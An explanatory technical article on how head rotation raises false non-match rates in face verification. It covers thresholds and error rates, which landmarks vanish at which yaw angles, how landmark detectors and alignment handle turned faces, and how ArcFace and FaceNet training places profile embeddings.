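# Head rotation and false non-matches in face verification

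## Face verification, its threshold and its two kinds of error

Face verification is the automatic comparison of two face images to decide whether they show the same person. The reference image is usually an earlier frontal photograph, such as a passport picture or the one a phone took when its owner set it up. The probe image is new. People encounter face verification when they unlock a phone, board an aircraft or sit an exam at home. It works best when they look straight into the camera. As the head turns away, the system rejects the right person more often, and past some angle it does so most of the time.

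Head rotation has been a problem for face recognition since the field began. In 1966 Woodrow Bledsoe and two colleagues put "great variability in head rotation and tilt" at the top of their list of obstacles to recognising faces by computer (quoted in Kim, Jain and Liu, *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, 2025). Unlike modern systems, Bledsoe's compared about twenty distances between points on the face, which people had to mark by hand.

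### From photograph to decision

A verifier runs several programs in sequence, and the neural network that gets most of the attention is only one of them. First, a detector finds the face in the photograph and draws a box around it. Another program then locates the landmarks, which are named points such as the eye corners, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The verifier aligns the image by shifting, rotating and scaling it until the landmarks fall on fixed positions. The widely used network ArcFace, for example, takes an image 112 pixels square. In *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research*, de Freitas Pereira, Schmidli and colleagues (2022) placed the eyes of frontal faces on row 52 of that image, in columns 38 and 74.

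The network turns the aligned picture into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often 128 or 512. Its developers have trained it to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. No number in the list stands for the length of the nose or the width of the mouth. Kim and colleagues point out that the network blends all visible cues, including scars, expression and age, so it is hard to tell which of them contributed to a decision. Nobody can therefore tell from an embedding that a rejection came from, say, a missing eye corner.

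The verifier usually computes the embedding of the reference image once and stores it. When a probe arrives, it computes a second embedding and measures the distance between the two. A common choice is the ordinary straight-line distance, extended from three dimensions to *n*:

d(a, b) = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²)

Here a and b are the two embeddings. The verifier accepts the pair as the same person if d is no larger than a fixed threshold T, and rejects it otherwise. Many systems instead compute a similarity score, which rises as the faces look more alike, and accept pairs that score above the threshold. The same argument applies to these systems, with low similarity in place of large distance.

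Errors early in the chain affect the final distance. For example, if the landmark program misplaces an eye corner, the network receives a badly aligned picture, and the distance can be large even if the network works correctly.

### Two ways to be wrong

A pair of images of the same person is a genuine pair, and a pair of images of different people is an impostor pair. The verifier can reject the former or accept the latter, and each mistake has its own rate:

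- False non-match rate: FNMR(T) = genuine pairs with d > T, divided by all genuine pairs
- False match rate: FMR(T) = impostor pairs with d ≤ T, divided by all impostor pairs

A small invented example shows how the two depend on each other. Suppose that a verifier compares ten genuine pairs and ten impostor pairs and finds these distances:

- Genuine: 0.31, 0.36, 0.40, 0.44, 0.47, 0.52, 0.56, 0.63, 0.71, 0.88
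- Impostor: 0.58, 0.67, 0.74, 0.79, 0.83, 0.86, 0.91, 0.95, 1.02, 1.10

| Threshold | Genuine pairs rejected | FNMR | Impostor pairs accepted | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 0.75 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 3 of 10 | 30% |

The stricter threshold rejects four genuine pairs and accepts no impostor pairs, while the looser one rejects one genuine pair and accepts three impostor pairs. No threshold brings both error rates to zero, because the two groups overlap. The genuine pair with the largest distance, 0.88, is further apart than six of the ten impostor pairs. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, and only a better network or better pictures can separate the groups.

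Suppose the people in the genuine pairs turn their heads, and this adds 0.20 to each of their distances while the impostor distances stay the same. (A real turn would not add the same amount to every pair.) The FNMR rises from 10% to 40% at the threshold of 0.75, and from 40% to 90% at 0.55. A tester would therefore report majority failure, an FNMR above 50%, at the stricter threshold but not at the looser one, even with the same network and the same faces. The angle at which a verifier "starts to fail" means little without the threshold, or at least the FMR at that threshold.

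Patrick Grother, who runs the face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that a single percentage cannot express an algorithm's accuracy. Describing it takes both error rates, and how much each matters depends on the use.

### How testers and operators fix the threshold

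In security work, one usually decides first what share of impostors to tolerate. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017) plots each algorithm's FMR against its threshold, so that users can look up the threshold that gives the FMR they want. To find this threshold, one sorts the distances of a large number of impostor pairs and sets the threshold so that the tolerated share falls at or below it. With 10,000 impostor pairs and a target of 0.1%, ten of the distances should be at or below the threshold. The ten pairs in the example above are too few for this, since zero false matches in ten is compatible with a true rate of one in a thousand and also with one in twenty.

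When NIST revised its guidance on digital identity, it tightened the required FMR from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. For its study of demographic differences, NIST used a lower target of 3 in 100,000. It took the threshold from a separate experiment with impostor pairs of police mugshots and applied it to all comparisons. This procedure sets no target for the FNMR; its value follows from the threshold. Tightening the FMR can only raise the FNMR or leave it the same.

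If testers choose the threshold using the same images they later use to measure errors, the verifier looks more accurate than it is. De Freitas Pereira and colleagues avoided this by using different people for each step. Their images of turned heads came from Multi-PIE, a studio dataset of 337 people photographed from 15 viewpoints. They used 64 people as development data to find the threshold at which the FMR was 0.1%, and 65 others to measure the errors at that threshold.

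They also used one threshold for all head angles, because a deployed verifier applies the same threshold to frontal and profile images. When they gave each angle its own threshold, the error rates dropped sharply. Studies that set a separate threshold for each angle measure an easier task than the one a deployed verifier performs.

### Verification is not identification

Verification compares one face with one other, while identification compares one face, the probe, with a gallery of stored faces to find out who the person is. Kim and colleagues divide identification into closed and open searches. In a closed search, the person is known to be in the gallery, and the system only has to rank the candidates. In an open search, the person may not be in the gallery, so the system must also be able to report that there is no match.

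The usual score for a closed search is rank-1 accuracy, the share of probes for which the nearest face in the gallery belongs to the right person. It does not use a threshold. A turned face can lie at a distance of 0.90 from its own reference image, far beyond either threshold in the example, and still count as a rank-1 success if everyone else in the gallery lies at 0.95 or more. A system can therefore have high rank-1 accuracy at a given angle and still fail most verifications at that angle. Much of the older research on head rotation reports only rank-1 accuracy, so its results cannot be read as verification rates.

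The gap can be large. De Freitas Pereira and colleagues tested their networks on IJB-C, a benchmark of varied photographs and videos, with a gallery of 1,170 people and another 1,759 probes of people outside it. In the closed search, the best network put the right person first up to 90% of the time. With a threshold that let through only one in a thousand of the outsiders, every network identified the right person well under 40% of the time. According to NIST, rank-based accuracy suits police investigations after the event, while accuracy at a threshold suits automated uses such as aircraft boarding, where false positives must be rare and staff seldom step in.

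For systems that search a gallery by making N separate one-to-one comparisons, NIST gives a formula that connects the two tasks. A search for someone who is not in the gallery raises a false alarm unless all N comparisons come out as non-matches, so

false positive identification rate = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

which is roughly N × FMR as long as the FMR is far below 1/N. With an FMR of 0.1% and a gallery of 100 people the rate is about 9.5%, and with 1,000 people it is about 63%. Operators of large galleries thus need very strict thresholds, and strict thresholds are hard on turned faces. The formula does not hold for every product, since a significant minority of search algorithms work in some other way.

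### Turned heads and hidden features

Three angles describe how a head is oriented. Yaw is a turn to the left or right, as in shaking the head. Pitch is a nod up or down. Roll is a tilt towards one shoulder. A frontal image has 0° on all three, and a full profile has a yaw of 90° to either side. "Rotation" alone means yaw, which most of the experiments vary. Multi-PIE, for instance, covers the range from one profile to the other in steps of 15°.

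Roll does the least harm. Merkle, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022) explain in *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images*, a survey for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, that alignment can correct roll because a tilted face is a frontal face rotated within the picture. Yaw and pitch do more harm because they change which parts of the face the camera can see.

Self-occlusion occurs when one part of the face hides another, or when the face curves out of view. In a profile, the nose and the curve of the cheek hide the far eye. External occlusion occurs when something else hides part of the face, such as sunglasses, a scarf, a medical mask, a hand or a mobile phone. Merkle and colleagues distinguish the two and treat self-occlusion as a matter of pose. The distinction is useful because a mask hides the mouth but leaves the eyes where they were, whereas a turn of the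 head hides some features and changes the appearance of all the rest.

People often turn their heads when they aren't posing for a photograph. In remote exams, proctoring software compares the candidate with an earlier photograph before the exam and may then silently take more pictures at random moments, while the candidate reads, thinks or looks away. Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022), in *Watching the watchers*, found that 99 of the 180 US law schools they surveyed used one such product, Examplify. A false non-match at the start can keep a candidate out of the exam, and one during the exam can flag the candidate for review by a person who may initially presume guilt.

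At an automatic border gate, a false non-match usually means only a second attempt or a walk to an officer's desk, but it affects a great many travellers. The European Union's Entry/Exit System requires frontal images partly for this reason. Turned heads are still a concern, so NIST's current verification test has a separate category for comparisons of border and visa images at a yaw of 45° or more. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reported on this category in early 2026. Surveillance cameras are the hardest case because people rarely look into them, as Ding and Tao (2015) observe in *A Comprehensive Survey on Pose-Invariant Face Recognition*. A missed match there may let a wanted person walk past. Most surveillance work is identification rather than verification, but a turned face poses the same problem in both.

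Merkle and colleagues say that current systems handle slight deviations from frontal but still have trouble with strong ones, and that the border between the two depends on the algorithm. That is surely right, but it leaves open how fast the FNMR rises with yaw and at what angle a given verifier begins to reject most genuine pairs.

The cause of a rise in FNMR with yaw is also uncertain, because turning the head changes several things in the image at once. Ding and Tao list four difficulties: self-occlusion removes information, the features that remain visible move to different places in the image, their shapes warp, and turned faces often come with poor resolution or poor light. A rise in FNMR therefore does not by itself show that hidden landmarks are the cause, though that is the common explanation. It would have been almost literally true of Bledsoe's system, which could not measure the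 distance to a point the camera had not captured. A modern verifier needs landmarks to align the face, but its network computes the embedding from the whole picture rather than by comparing landmarks with one another.

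## Which facial landmarks are hidden at which angle

Every facial landmark shifts in the image as soon as the head starts to turn, but the eyes and mouth corners, which verifiers mostly use for alignment, stay visible until the head has turned much further. Simple geometry gives the approximate angles at which they disappear, and these can be checked against hand-labelled photographs.

### How yaw moves and narrows the face

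Take a face that looks straight into a distant camera. For each point on it, let x be the distance in millimetres to one side of the midline, and z the distance by which the point sticks out in front of the pupils. If the head now turns towards the side where x is positive, the point appears in the picture at

x' = x cos(yaw) + z sin(yaw)

Its height does not change. The eye on the positive-x side is called the far eye because the turn moves it away from the camera.

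The first term describes foreshortening. Suppose the pupils are 64 mm apart, a plausible figure for an adult but an assumption here. They have z = 0, so their apparent spacing is 64 cos(yaw), which comes to 45 mm at 45° and 32 mm at 60°. The second term moves anything that sticks out. A nose tip 30 mm in front of the pupils (also an assumption) slides towards the far side of the face:

| Yaw | Apparent distance between the pupils | Sideways shift of the nose tip |
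|---|---|---|
| 0° | 64 mm | 0 mm |
| 15° | 62 mm | 8 mm |
| 30° | 55 mm | 15 mm |
| 45° | 45 mm | 21 mm |
| 60° | 32 mm | 26 mm |
| 75° | 17 mm | 29 mm |
| 90° | 0 mm | 30 mm |

At 45°, the far pupil appears 23 mm from the midpoint between the eyes, and the nose tip is slightly closer to the midpoint. At 60°, the far pupil is only 16 mm from the midpoint, and the nose tip has moved past it. The left-to-right order of the features then differs from that of a frontal face, and shifting, rotating or scaling the flat picture cannot restore the frontal order. These changes can occur without any landmark being hidden. At 30°, both eyes, the nose tip and both mouth corners are clearly visible, but the eye spacing has shrunk by 13% and the nose tip has moved more than halfway to the far pupil.

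### How a landmark drops out of view

A landmark can disappear because the face curves away from the camera. A patch of skin on the far side that faces α degrees sideways from straight ahead will, after the turn, face yaw + α degrees away from the camera. It then appears at cos(yaw + α) of its true width and vanishes when the sum reaches 90°. A patch of the far temple with α = 70° disappears at a yaw of 20°, and a patch of the far cheek with α = 45° disappears at 45°. On the near side, yaw subtracts from α, so the matching patch of cheek faces the camera directly at a yaw of 45°. A turn therefore shows some parts of the near side better than a frontal photograph does.

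A landmark can also disappear behind another part of the face while its own surface still faces the camera. The most important case is the far eye behind the bridge of the nose. Let the far pupil lie 32 mm from the midline and the bridge d mm in front of it. In the picture, the pupil appears at 32 cos(yaw) and the bridge at d sin(yaw). The bridge reaches the pupil when the two are equal, and covers it once

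tan(yaw) > 32/d

This happens at about 61° if d is 18 mm and at about 73° if d is 10 mm. Both values of d are assumptions, and the angle depends heavily on d.

Plastic surgeons measure how far the root of the nose lies in front of the cornea, which is similar to d. *Radix saw*, an article on nose surgery, gives a normal range of about 9–14 mm. The pupil sits roughly 3 mm behind the front of the cornea, so d would be 12–17 mm and the bridge would cover the pupil at a yaw between 62° and 69°. However, surgeons do not agree on the range. *Preoperative anthropometric assessment of nasal aesthetic parameters in iranian rhinoplasty candidates* (Aharipour, Behdarvandi and Shirafkan, 2026) used a reference range of 4–9 mm, which would put the angle between 69° and 78°. Of its 60 patients, 57 fell outside that range, but the records don't show whether they were above or below it. People who want nose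 surgery are also a poor sample for estimating the average nose.

The formula also treats the bridge as a thin line. If its far edge lies 5 mm from the midline, the 32 in the formula becomes 27, and the range of angles for d = 12–17 mm drops to 58–66°.

The field of view of one eye offers a rough check on these numbers, because any part of the face that blocks the eye's view of a camera also blocks the camera's view of the pupil. According to *Varieties of pictorial vision*, the nose, brows and cheekbones limit this field. *Claimed Effects, Outcome Variables and Methods of Measurement for Health Claims*, a review that covers vision tests, gives its normal extent as about 60° towards the nose and 100° towards the temple. The 60° limit fits the calculation well, although the retina may also contribute to it. The 100° limit is consistent with the near eye remaining visible in a full profile.

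The angle at which the nose hides the far eye must vary from person to person. *Interpupillary Distance and Peripapillary Myopic Changes*, a pilot study of glaucoma patients, notes that flatter nasal bridges block less of the view towards the nose. By the same reasoning, a camera would still see the far eye at larger rotation angles on such faces.

### The order of loss

The same calculation works for any landmark that has something in front of it at about the same height. One divides the sideways distance between the two by the distance in depth, and the result is the tangent of the yaw at which the landmark vanishes. The sizes below are round assumptions for an adult face:

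| Landmark on the far side | Distance from the midline | What hides it | Distance in front | Yaw at which it vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing of the nostril | 17 mm | Nose tip | 20 mm | 40° |
| Inner eye corner | 16 mm | Nose bridge | 17 mm | 43° |
| Mouth corner | 25 mm | Middle of the lips | 12 mm | 64° |
| Pupil | 32 mm | Nose bridge | 15 mm | 65° |

A difference of a few millimetres between faces shifts these angles by five or ten degrees, so neighbouring rows could swap order, but the broad sequence is more reliable. The far ear and temple disappear first, because they are nearly edge-on even in a frontal photograph. The far jawline and cheek follow, then the far side of the nose and the inner corner of the far eye, and finally the rest of that eye and the far mouth corner, at roughly the same time. The nose tip and chin lie on the midline and stay visible as part of the outline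 up to 90°. The near eye and near mouth corner also stay visible up to that angle.

In *3D Facial Landmark Detection under Large Yaw and Expression Variations*, Perakis, Passalis and colleagues designed a landmark detector for three-dimensional scans that accounts for this loss. For frontal scans they used eight landmarks: the four eye corners, the nose tip, the two mouth corners and the chin tip. For half-profile and profile scans they used five, leaving out both corners of the far eye and the far mouth corner.

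### What people can see in photographs

In the Multi-PIE photographs, both eyes can be labelled by hand up to 45°. Beyond that, de Freitas Pereira and colleagues treated only one eye as visible and aligned the face by that eye and the corner of the mouth. Because the viewpoints are 15° apart, the other eye could be lost from view anywhere above 45° and up to 60°.

That is somewhat earlier than the 62–69° calculated for the pupil. One likely reason is that the far eye becomes too hard to label before the nose covers it. The eyes sit on a curved face and point slightly outwards. If the opening of the far eye is 30 mm wide and faces 20° to the side, then at a yaw of 60° it appears only about 5 mm wide, which is cos(80°), or 17%, of its full width. By then the bridge of the nose already hides the inner corner, so a person marking the centre of the eye can see only a sliver of lid and lashes.

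The stated angles are not exact either. Perakis and colleagues computed yaw from side scans that the database's creators had labelled 45° and 60°, and found values as high as 69° in the first group and 82° in the second. An error that large can move a face from "both eyes visible" to "one eye visible", so a claim that a landmark vanishes at 60° in a particular dataset may be off by ten degrees or more.

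### Pitch

Nodding multiplies vertical distances in the image, such as the one from eyes to mouth, by the cosine of the pitch, but leaves the distance between the eyes unchanged. When the head tips forward, the brow covers the eyes and the nose tip covers the upper lip. When it tips back, the cheeks cover the eyes. The visual field again gives a rough estimate of the limits. One eye sees about 60° upwards and 70° downwards, so the pupils should disappear from the camera's view at a forward pitch of around 60° and a backward pitch of around 70°.

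Yaw hides landmarks on one half of the face and leaves the other half complete. Because faces are nearly symmetrical, much of what is hidden has a visible counterpart. Pitch instead hides the left and right landmarks of a pair at the same time.

### What landmark detectors do with hidden points

Many landmark detectors use a neural network to produce a heatmap for each landmark, a coarse grid of scores laid over the picture, and then pick the cell with the highest score. Some cell always has the highest score, so they give a position for the far eye corner even when it is behind the nose. *LUVLi Face Alignment* (Kumar, Marks and colleagues, 2020) observed that almost all the leading detectors of the time output positions with no indication of how reliable they were. A verifier that uses these positions cannot distinguish visible landmarks from hidden ones whose positions were guessed, and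 a bad guess spoils the alignment.

The guess depends on the examples from which the detector learned. People are poor at locating self-occluded points, as Kumar and colleagues point out, though they are good at locating points behind a hand or a pair of goggles. The makers of training datasets have dealt with this in different ways:

- 300W-LP-2D, a synthetic dataset, places hidden points where they would appear if the face were transparent.
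- WFLW and AFLW-68 move them to the visible edge that the face would have if it had no nose.
- Menpo 2D uses 68 landmarks for nearly frontal faces and a separate set of 39 for profiles, and the two sets only partly correspond.
- AFLW records which of its 21 landmarks are self-occluded.

Two detectors trained under different labelling rules can put the same hidden eye corner in quite different places, and each placement can be correct by the standard of that detector's training data. Part of the error measured when comparing detectors on turned faces may therefore reflect only the difference in rules.

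Some detectors estimate whether each landmark is visible as well as where it is. *Robust Facial Landmark Detection under Significant Head Poses and Occlusion* (2017) describes one that treats the face as an object that can hide its own landmarks. The detector estimates how likely each landmark is to be visible, uses these estimates to weight the landmarks when locating them, and repeats both steps until the results converge.

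Kumar and colleagues relabelled over 19,000 photographs from AFLW, with yaw of up to 120° to either side. They marked each of 68 landmarks as unoccluded, self-occluded or externally occluded, and gave no position for the self-occluded ones. They then trained a detector, LUVLi, to output each landmark's position, the uncertainty of that position and the probability that the landmark is visible. On the test photographs, the average probability of being visible was 0.98 for unoccluded landmarks and 0.13 for self-occluded ones. LUVLi correctly classified 99% of unoccluded landmarks as visible and 88% of self-occluded ones as not visible.

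They also measured position errors by pose, as a percentage of the size of the box around the face. On a face 200 pixels across, 1% is 2 pixels. DU-Net is the earlier detector from which they built LUVLi:

| Detector | Frontal | Half-profile | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| DU-Net | 1.89% | 2.50% | 1.92% |
| LUVLi | 1.74% | 1.79% | 1.25% |

LUVLi's error may be lowest on profiles because of how the error is calculated, not because profiles are the easiest faces. Hidden landmarks have no true position, so they add nothing to the sum of errors, but the formula as Kumar and colleagues print it still divides that sum by the total number of landmarks. If 30 of the 68 landmarks were hidden in a profile, an error of 1.25% would correspond to 2.2% per visible landmark, which is worse than the frontal result. The comparison between the two detectors is not affected, because the same landmarks were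 hidden for both. But the table cannot show that landmark detection improves in profile, and it does not measure how far off the guesses for hidden landmarks are.

Three-dimensional scans give a more direct comparison across angles. Perakis and colleagues measured landmark errors in millimetres and averaged them over the eight landmarks used for frontal scans or the five used for side scans. The average error was smallest on the frontal scans and largest on the scans labelled 60°, but it stayed below 6.3 mm. They attributed the increase to missing data around the nose and chin, which distorted the local shape their detector used to find landmarks. They had excluded every scan in which an expected landmark was hidden, so the errors grew with yaw even for visible landmarks.

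### When the software finds no face

A detector can also miss the face entirely, which leaves no landmarks or embedding to compare. The measurements of detection failure by angle are about ten years old. Aila (2016), in *Assessing the Match Performance of Non-Ideal Operational Facial Images*, rotated 3D face scans to known angles and ran the resulting images through two commercial matchers. MegaMatcher found no face at yaws greater than 40° or at pitches of 50° and 60°, and it also failed on four of eight combinations of yaw and pitch. Cognitec's FaceVACS, which had been optimised for turned faces, was better at finding them, so one product could detect a face at an angle where the other missed it.

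Banerjee, Brogan and colleagues (2016), in *To Frontalize or Not To Frontalize*, ran a larger test on Multi-PIE. They combined three landmark detectors with two frontalization programs, which compute a frontal view from a turned face. All six combinations failed often beyond 40°. In some failures, the detector could not find the 68 points it needed. In others, it misplaced one or two, and the frontalization program could not compute a valid rotation. They did not count the two kinds of failure separately, so their failure rates are an upper limit on how often the detector could not find the points.

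Neither result describes current software. By 2020, for example, LUVLi located visible landmarks in profiles to within a few per cent of the face size. But missed faces still complicate the measurement of error rates. If a tester counts a missed face as a rejection, the FNMR at large angles includes the detector's failures. If the tester drops it, the FNMR covers only the faces that the software found, and is lower than the rate a user would experience.

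In their Multi-PIE tests, De Freitas Pereira and colleagues gave every network hand-labelled landmarks instead of a detector's output. Their error rates on turned faces therefore exclude missed faces and landmarks misplaced by software, both of which can affect a deployed verifier because it relies on a detector.

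## How a turned face ends up beyond the distance threshold

In a common but mistaken account of face recognition, the software measures the distances between features such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and checks them against the stored photograph. This would make the effect of turning the head easy to explain, because turning shrinks some of those distances in the image and hides features needed to measure others.

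The account fits Bledsoe's 1966 system, but not today's verifiers, which compare embeddings. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) trained Google's FaceNet, an early embedding network, on 100 to 200 million face pictures of about 8 million people. The training used only pixels and each person's identity, with no hand-designed features. A detector drew a tight box around each face and the software resized the contents, so FaceNet did not need landmarks even for alignment.

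*ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) uses five landmarks, but only to cut out the 112-pixel crop that the network receives. A few later networks take landmark positions as an extra input. KP-RPE, which Kim and colleagues mention in their history of the field, uses them to encode where each patch of the picture lies relative to the others. It still outputs an embedding rather than a set of measurements.

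Networks may well respond to the proportions of a face. Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, cite a study that reconstructed faces from embeddings and found that the jawline and facial proportions mattered more than expression or head pose. A network that has learned such patterns outputs a complete embedding for any picture, including a full profile, whereas a program that needs the position of each eye corner lacks data when one is hidden. Turning the head therefore changes the distance between the two embeddings, and the verifier rejects the pair only if that distance passes the threshold.

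### How alignment distorts a turned face

The picture can go wrong before it reaches the network. In the ArcFace crop that de Freitas Pereira and colleagues used, the eyes of a frontal face lie 36 pixels apart on row 52. For faces with only one visible eye, they placed the corner of the mouth on row 91, which is 39 pixels below the eye. Take a face with these proportions and turn it. If the alignment program sets the scale by the eyes alone, it makes up for their foreshortening by enlarging the whole picture by 1/cos(yaw). The mouth then falls on

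row = 52 + 39/cos(yaw)

| Yaw | Enlargement | Row of the mouth |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 91 |
| 15° | 1.04 | 92 |
| 30° | 1.15 | 97 |
| 45° | 1.41 | 107 |
| 60° | 2.00 | 130 |

Because the crop has only 112 rows, it ends right below the mouth at a yaw of 45°, and the mouth falls outside it at just under 50°. Both eyes and both mouth corners are still visible to the camera at 45°, so hidden landmarks don't cause this distortion.

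De Freitas Pereira and colleagues aligned faces turned beyond 45° by one eye and the mouth corner instead. One point lies almost directly above the other, so the distance between them hardly changes with yaw. By the arithmetic above, the faces in their tests were about 40% too large at 45° and back to normal size at 60°. They estimated the positions for frontal faces from six sample pictures. Neither the ArcFace paper nor its code explains how to align a profile, so they found the positions for profiles by trial and error. An oversized face does not necessarily cause a false non-match, since ArcFace rejected none of their genuine pairs at 45°.

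The usual ArcFace alignment uses five points and avoids most of the enlargement. *face align*, a published script for this step, gives the target positions:

| Landmark | Column | Row |
|---|---|---|
| Eye on the left of the picture | 38.3 | 51.7 |
| Eye on the right | 73.5 | 51.5 |
| Nose tip | 56.0 | 71.7 |
| Mouth corner on the left | 41.5 | 92.4 |
| Mouth corner on the right | 70.7 | 92.2 |

The script can shift, rotate and rescale the picture, but only with the same scale for width and height. On a turned face, no such adjustment brings all five landmarks to their targets, so the script computes the one that minimises the sum of the squared errors. The heights of the eyes, nose and mouth already have the right proportions, and they largely determine the result.

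A face that matches the targets exactly when it is frontal shows how much this helps. As before, the nose tip lies 30 mm in front of the pupils, which are 64 mm apart, and the mouth corners are at the same depth as the pupils. The best fit enlarges this face by about 5% at both 45° and 60°, compared with 41% and 100% for alignment by the eyes alone. The mouth lands on row 93. The mismatch is now sideways. At 60° the eyes are 18 pixels apart instead of 35, and the nose tip lies 6 pixels beyond the far eye.

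Aligning with five points also reduces the error from a single misplaced landmark. If the detector places the far eye 5 pixels too close to the near one at 60°, aligning with the eyes alone raises the enlargement from 2.0 to 2.8. With five points, the same mistake changes the scale by about 2% and tilts the picture by nearly 3°.

At extreme angles, several landmarks can be wrong at once. Mesec and Jović (2025), in *Towards Large-Scale Pose-Invariant Face Recognition Using Face Defrontalization*, found that the standard five-point alignment often fails on profiles because of this. They needed matching frontal and profile pictures to train a program that generates profiles, so they set the scale by height instead. They aligned the frontal picture with the standard method, noted the pixel rows of the top of the nose and a mouth corner, and scaled the profile until the same two points fell on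 those rows. A verifier cannot copy this procedure directly, because it requires knowing beforehand that the frontal picture and the profile show the same person.

A second script called *face align* has separate target positions for frontal, turned and profile faces. The eyes are 33 pixels apart in the frontal set, 21 in the set for turned faces and 6 in the profile set. The vertical distance from eyes to mouth stays between 36 and 39 pixels in every set. These targets match the geometry of a turning head much better than a single frontal set does.

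Alignment matters because networks learn from aligned pictures. Kim, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *SapiensID* that fixed landmark positions make training easier by removing irrelevant variation, but the resulting networks perform poorly when alignment fails.

### Distance as an angle

FaceNet and ArcFace scale every embedding to a length of 1. Each face then becomes a point on a sphere, although the sphere has 128 or 512 dimensions instead of three, and two faces differ only in direction. If φ is the angle between two embeddings a and b, then

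- cosine similarity = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ = cos φ
- cosine distance = 1 − cos φ
- Euclidean (straight-line) distance = √(2 − 2 cos φ)

Both distances rise with the angle, so they rank pairs in the same order. A verifier can use either without changing any decisions if its operators also convert the threshold.

| Angle | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance | Squared Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
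| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90° | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 180° | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

Confusing distance scales can make one verifier look much stricter than another. Schroff and colleagues use the squared distance, which runs from 0 to 4. They show a few pairs of photographs with different poses and lighting, and note that a threshold of 1.1 would classify all of them correctly, but so few examples cannot establish an error rate. That threshold corresponds to an angle of 63° and a cosine distance of 0.55.

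Leroy and colleagues measured average distances on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a benchmark of photographs from uncontrolled settings. Images of the same person were a Euclidean distance of 0.67 apart for a FaceNet model and a cosine distance of 0.29 apart for an ArcFace model. These figures are not directly comparable, but converted to angles they are roughly 39° and 45°. For different people, the averages were 1.38 and 1.00, which is close to a right angle for both models.

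### What training rewards

FaceNet and ArcFace learn to tell people apart in different ways. FaceNet's training works with triplets: an anchor picture, a second picture of the same person and a picture of somebody else. The aim is

(distance to the same person)² + 0.2 < (distance to the other person)²

The 0.2 is the margin. Suppose the anchor is frontal, the same person's profile lies at a squared distance of 1.0, and a stranger's picture lies at 1.1. The left side is 1.2, so the triplet misses the target by 0.1, and training adjusts the network. Once the stranger's picture is at a squared distance above 1.2, this triplet has no further effect, even if the profile is still at 1.0. Schroff and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because pictures of one person can spread out as long as pictures of other people stay further away. It may be a drawback for a verifier with a fixed threshold,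 because the profile can satisfy the training target and still lie too far from the frontal picture for the verifier to accept it.

ArcFace's training instead gives each person in the training set a centre, which is a direction on the sphere. It compares the angle θ between a picture and its own person's centre with the angles θⱼ to everyone else's. Before the comparison, it adds a margin m of 0.5 radians, or about 29°, to θ:

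loss = −log [ e^(s cos(θ + m)) / (e^(s cos(θ + m)) + Σ e^(s cos θⱼ)) ]

The sum runs over all the other people, and s is a constant that Deng and colleagues set to 64. The fraction in the brackets acts as the probability that the picture belongs to the right person, and training pushes it toward 1.

A picture might lie 40° from its own centre and 65° from the only other one. Without the margin, the probability is practically 100%, so training has nothing left to correct. The margin makes the 40° count as 69°, which is further than the 65° to the other centre. The probability then falls to about 2%, so training keeps moving the picture towards its own centre.

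Training with a margin makes each person's pictures cluster more tightly, including those of people who weren't in the training data. Deng and colleagues compared ArcFace with a version that had no margin. On LFW, the average angle between a picture and the centre of that person's pictures was 28° with the margin and 34° without it. The nearest other person's centre was 66° to 67° away in both cases.

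Neither method contains a term for head angle. Both add up penalties over the training pictures, so common kinds of picture have the most influence. De Freitas Pereira and colleagues report that about 5% of the pictures in VGGFace, an older training set of 2.6 million images, show profiles. In such a set, a person's frontal pictures mostly determine where the centre lies, and the network has few examples to learn what a profile shares with a frontal view. FaceNet's training used about 40 pictures of each person at a time. If two of the 40 were profiles, only 76 of the 780 same-person pairs would match a profile with a frontal picture.

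The people who use a verifier are generally not in its training set, so no training step has pulled their profiles towards their frontal pictures. How close the two end up depends on how well the network generalises from other faces. In *Pose-Robust Face Recognition via Deep Residual Equivariant Mapping*, Cao, Rong and colleagues (2018) argue that the shortage of profiles in training data is a key reason for poor results on them. They add that learning an embedding that stays the same under large changes of pose is hard in any case. This makes it plausible that rare views end up far from frontal ones, but it doesn't show how much of the distance comes from the shortage.

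### Where turned faces land

Cao and colleagues plotted the embeddings of an 18-layer network. The frontal faces formed a separate group for each person, while profiles of different people clustered around the same point. The plot alone is weak evidence, because the plotting method, t-SNE, distorts distances when it reduces many dimensions to two, but the error counts support it. When they sorted the errors at a single threshold by the yaw of both images, most false non-matches came from pairs of a frontal and a profile image. False matches were concentrated among pairs in which both heads were turned far to the side. On this network, then, a profile often lay far from the same person's frontal image and close to other people's profiles.

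In the ArcFace paper, Deng and colleagues plotted the angles of genuine and impostor pairs on six benchmarks, using a 100-layer network trained on 5.8 million images. On the benchmarks with large differences in pose or age, the angles between genuine pairs were much wider and overlapped more with those between impostor pairs. The best threshold was also higher. A deployed verifier uses a single threshold, so if its operators chose that threshold for frontal pairs, the verifier will reject some turned pairs that a higher one would have accepted.

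These benchmarks contain different photographs of partly different people, so pose is not the only thing that varies. In *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry*, Öztürk and Marcel (2026) trained 180 networks and tested them on two sets of pictures of the same 500 people, one with frontal views only and one that also included profiles. For each person, they averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of that person's pictures. Adding the profiles lowered this average by 2.3 standard deviations. The average includes pairs that match in pose, so this drop probably understates the gap between a frontal picture and a profile.

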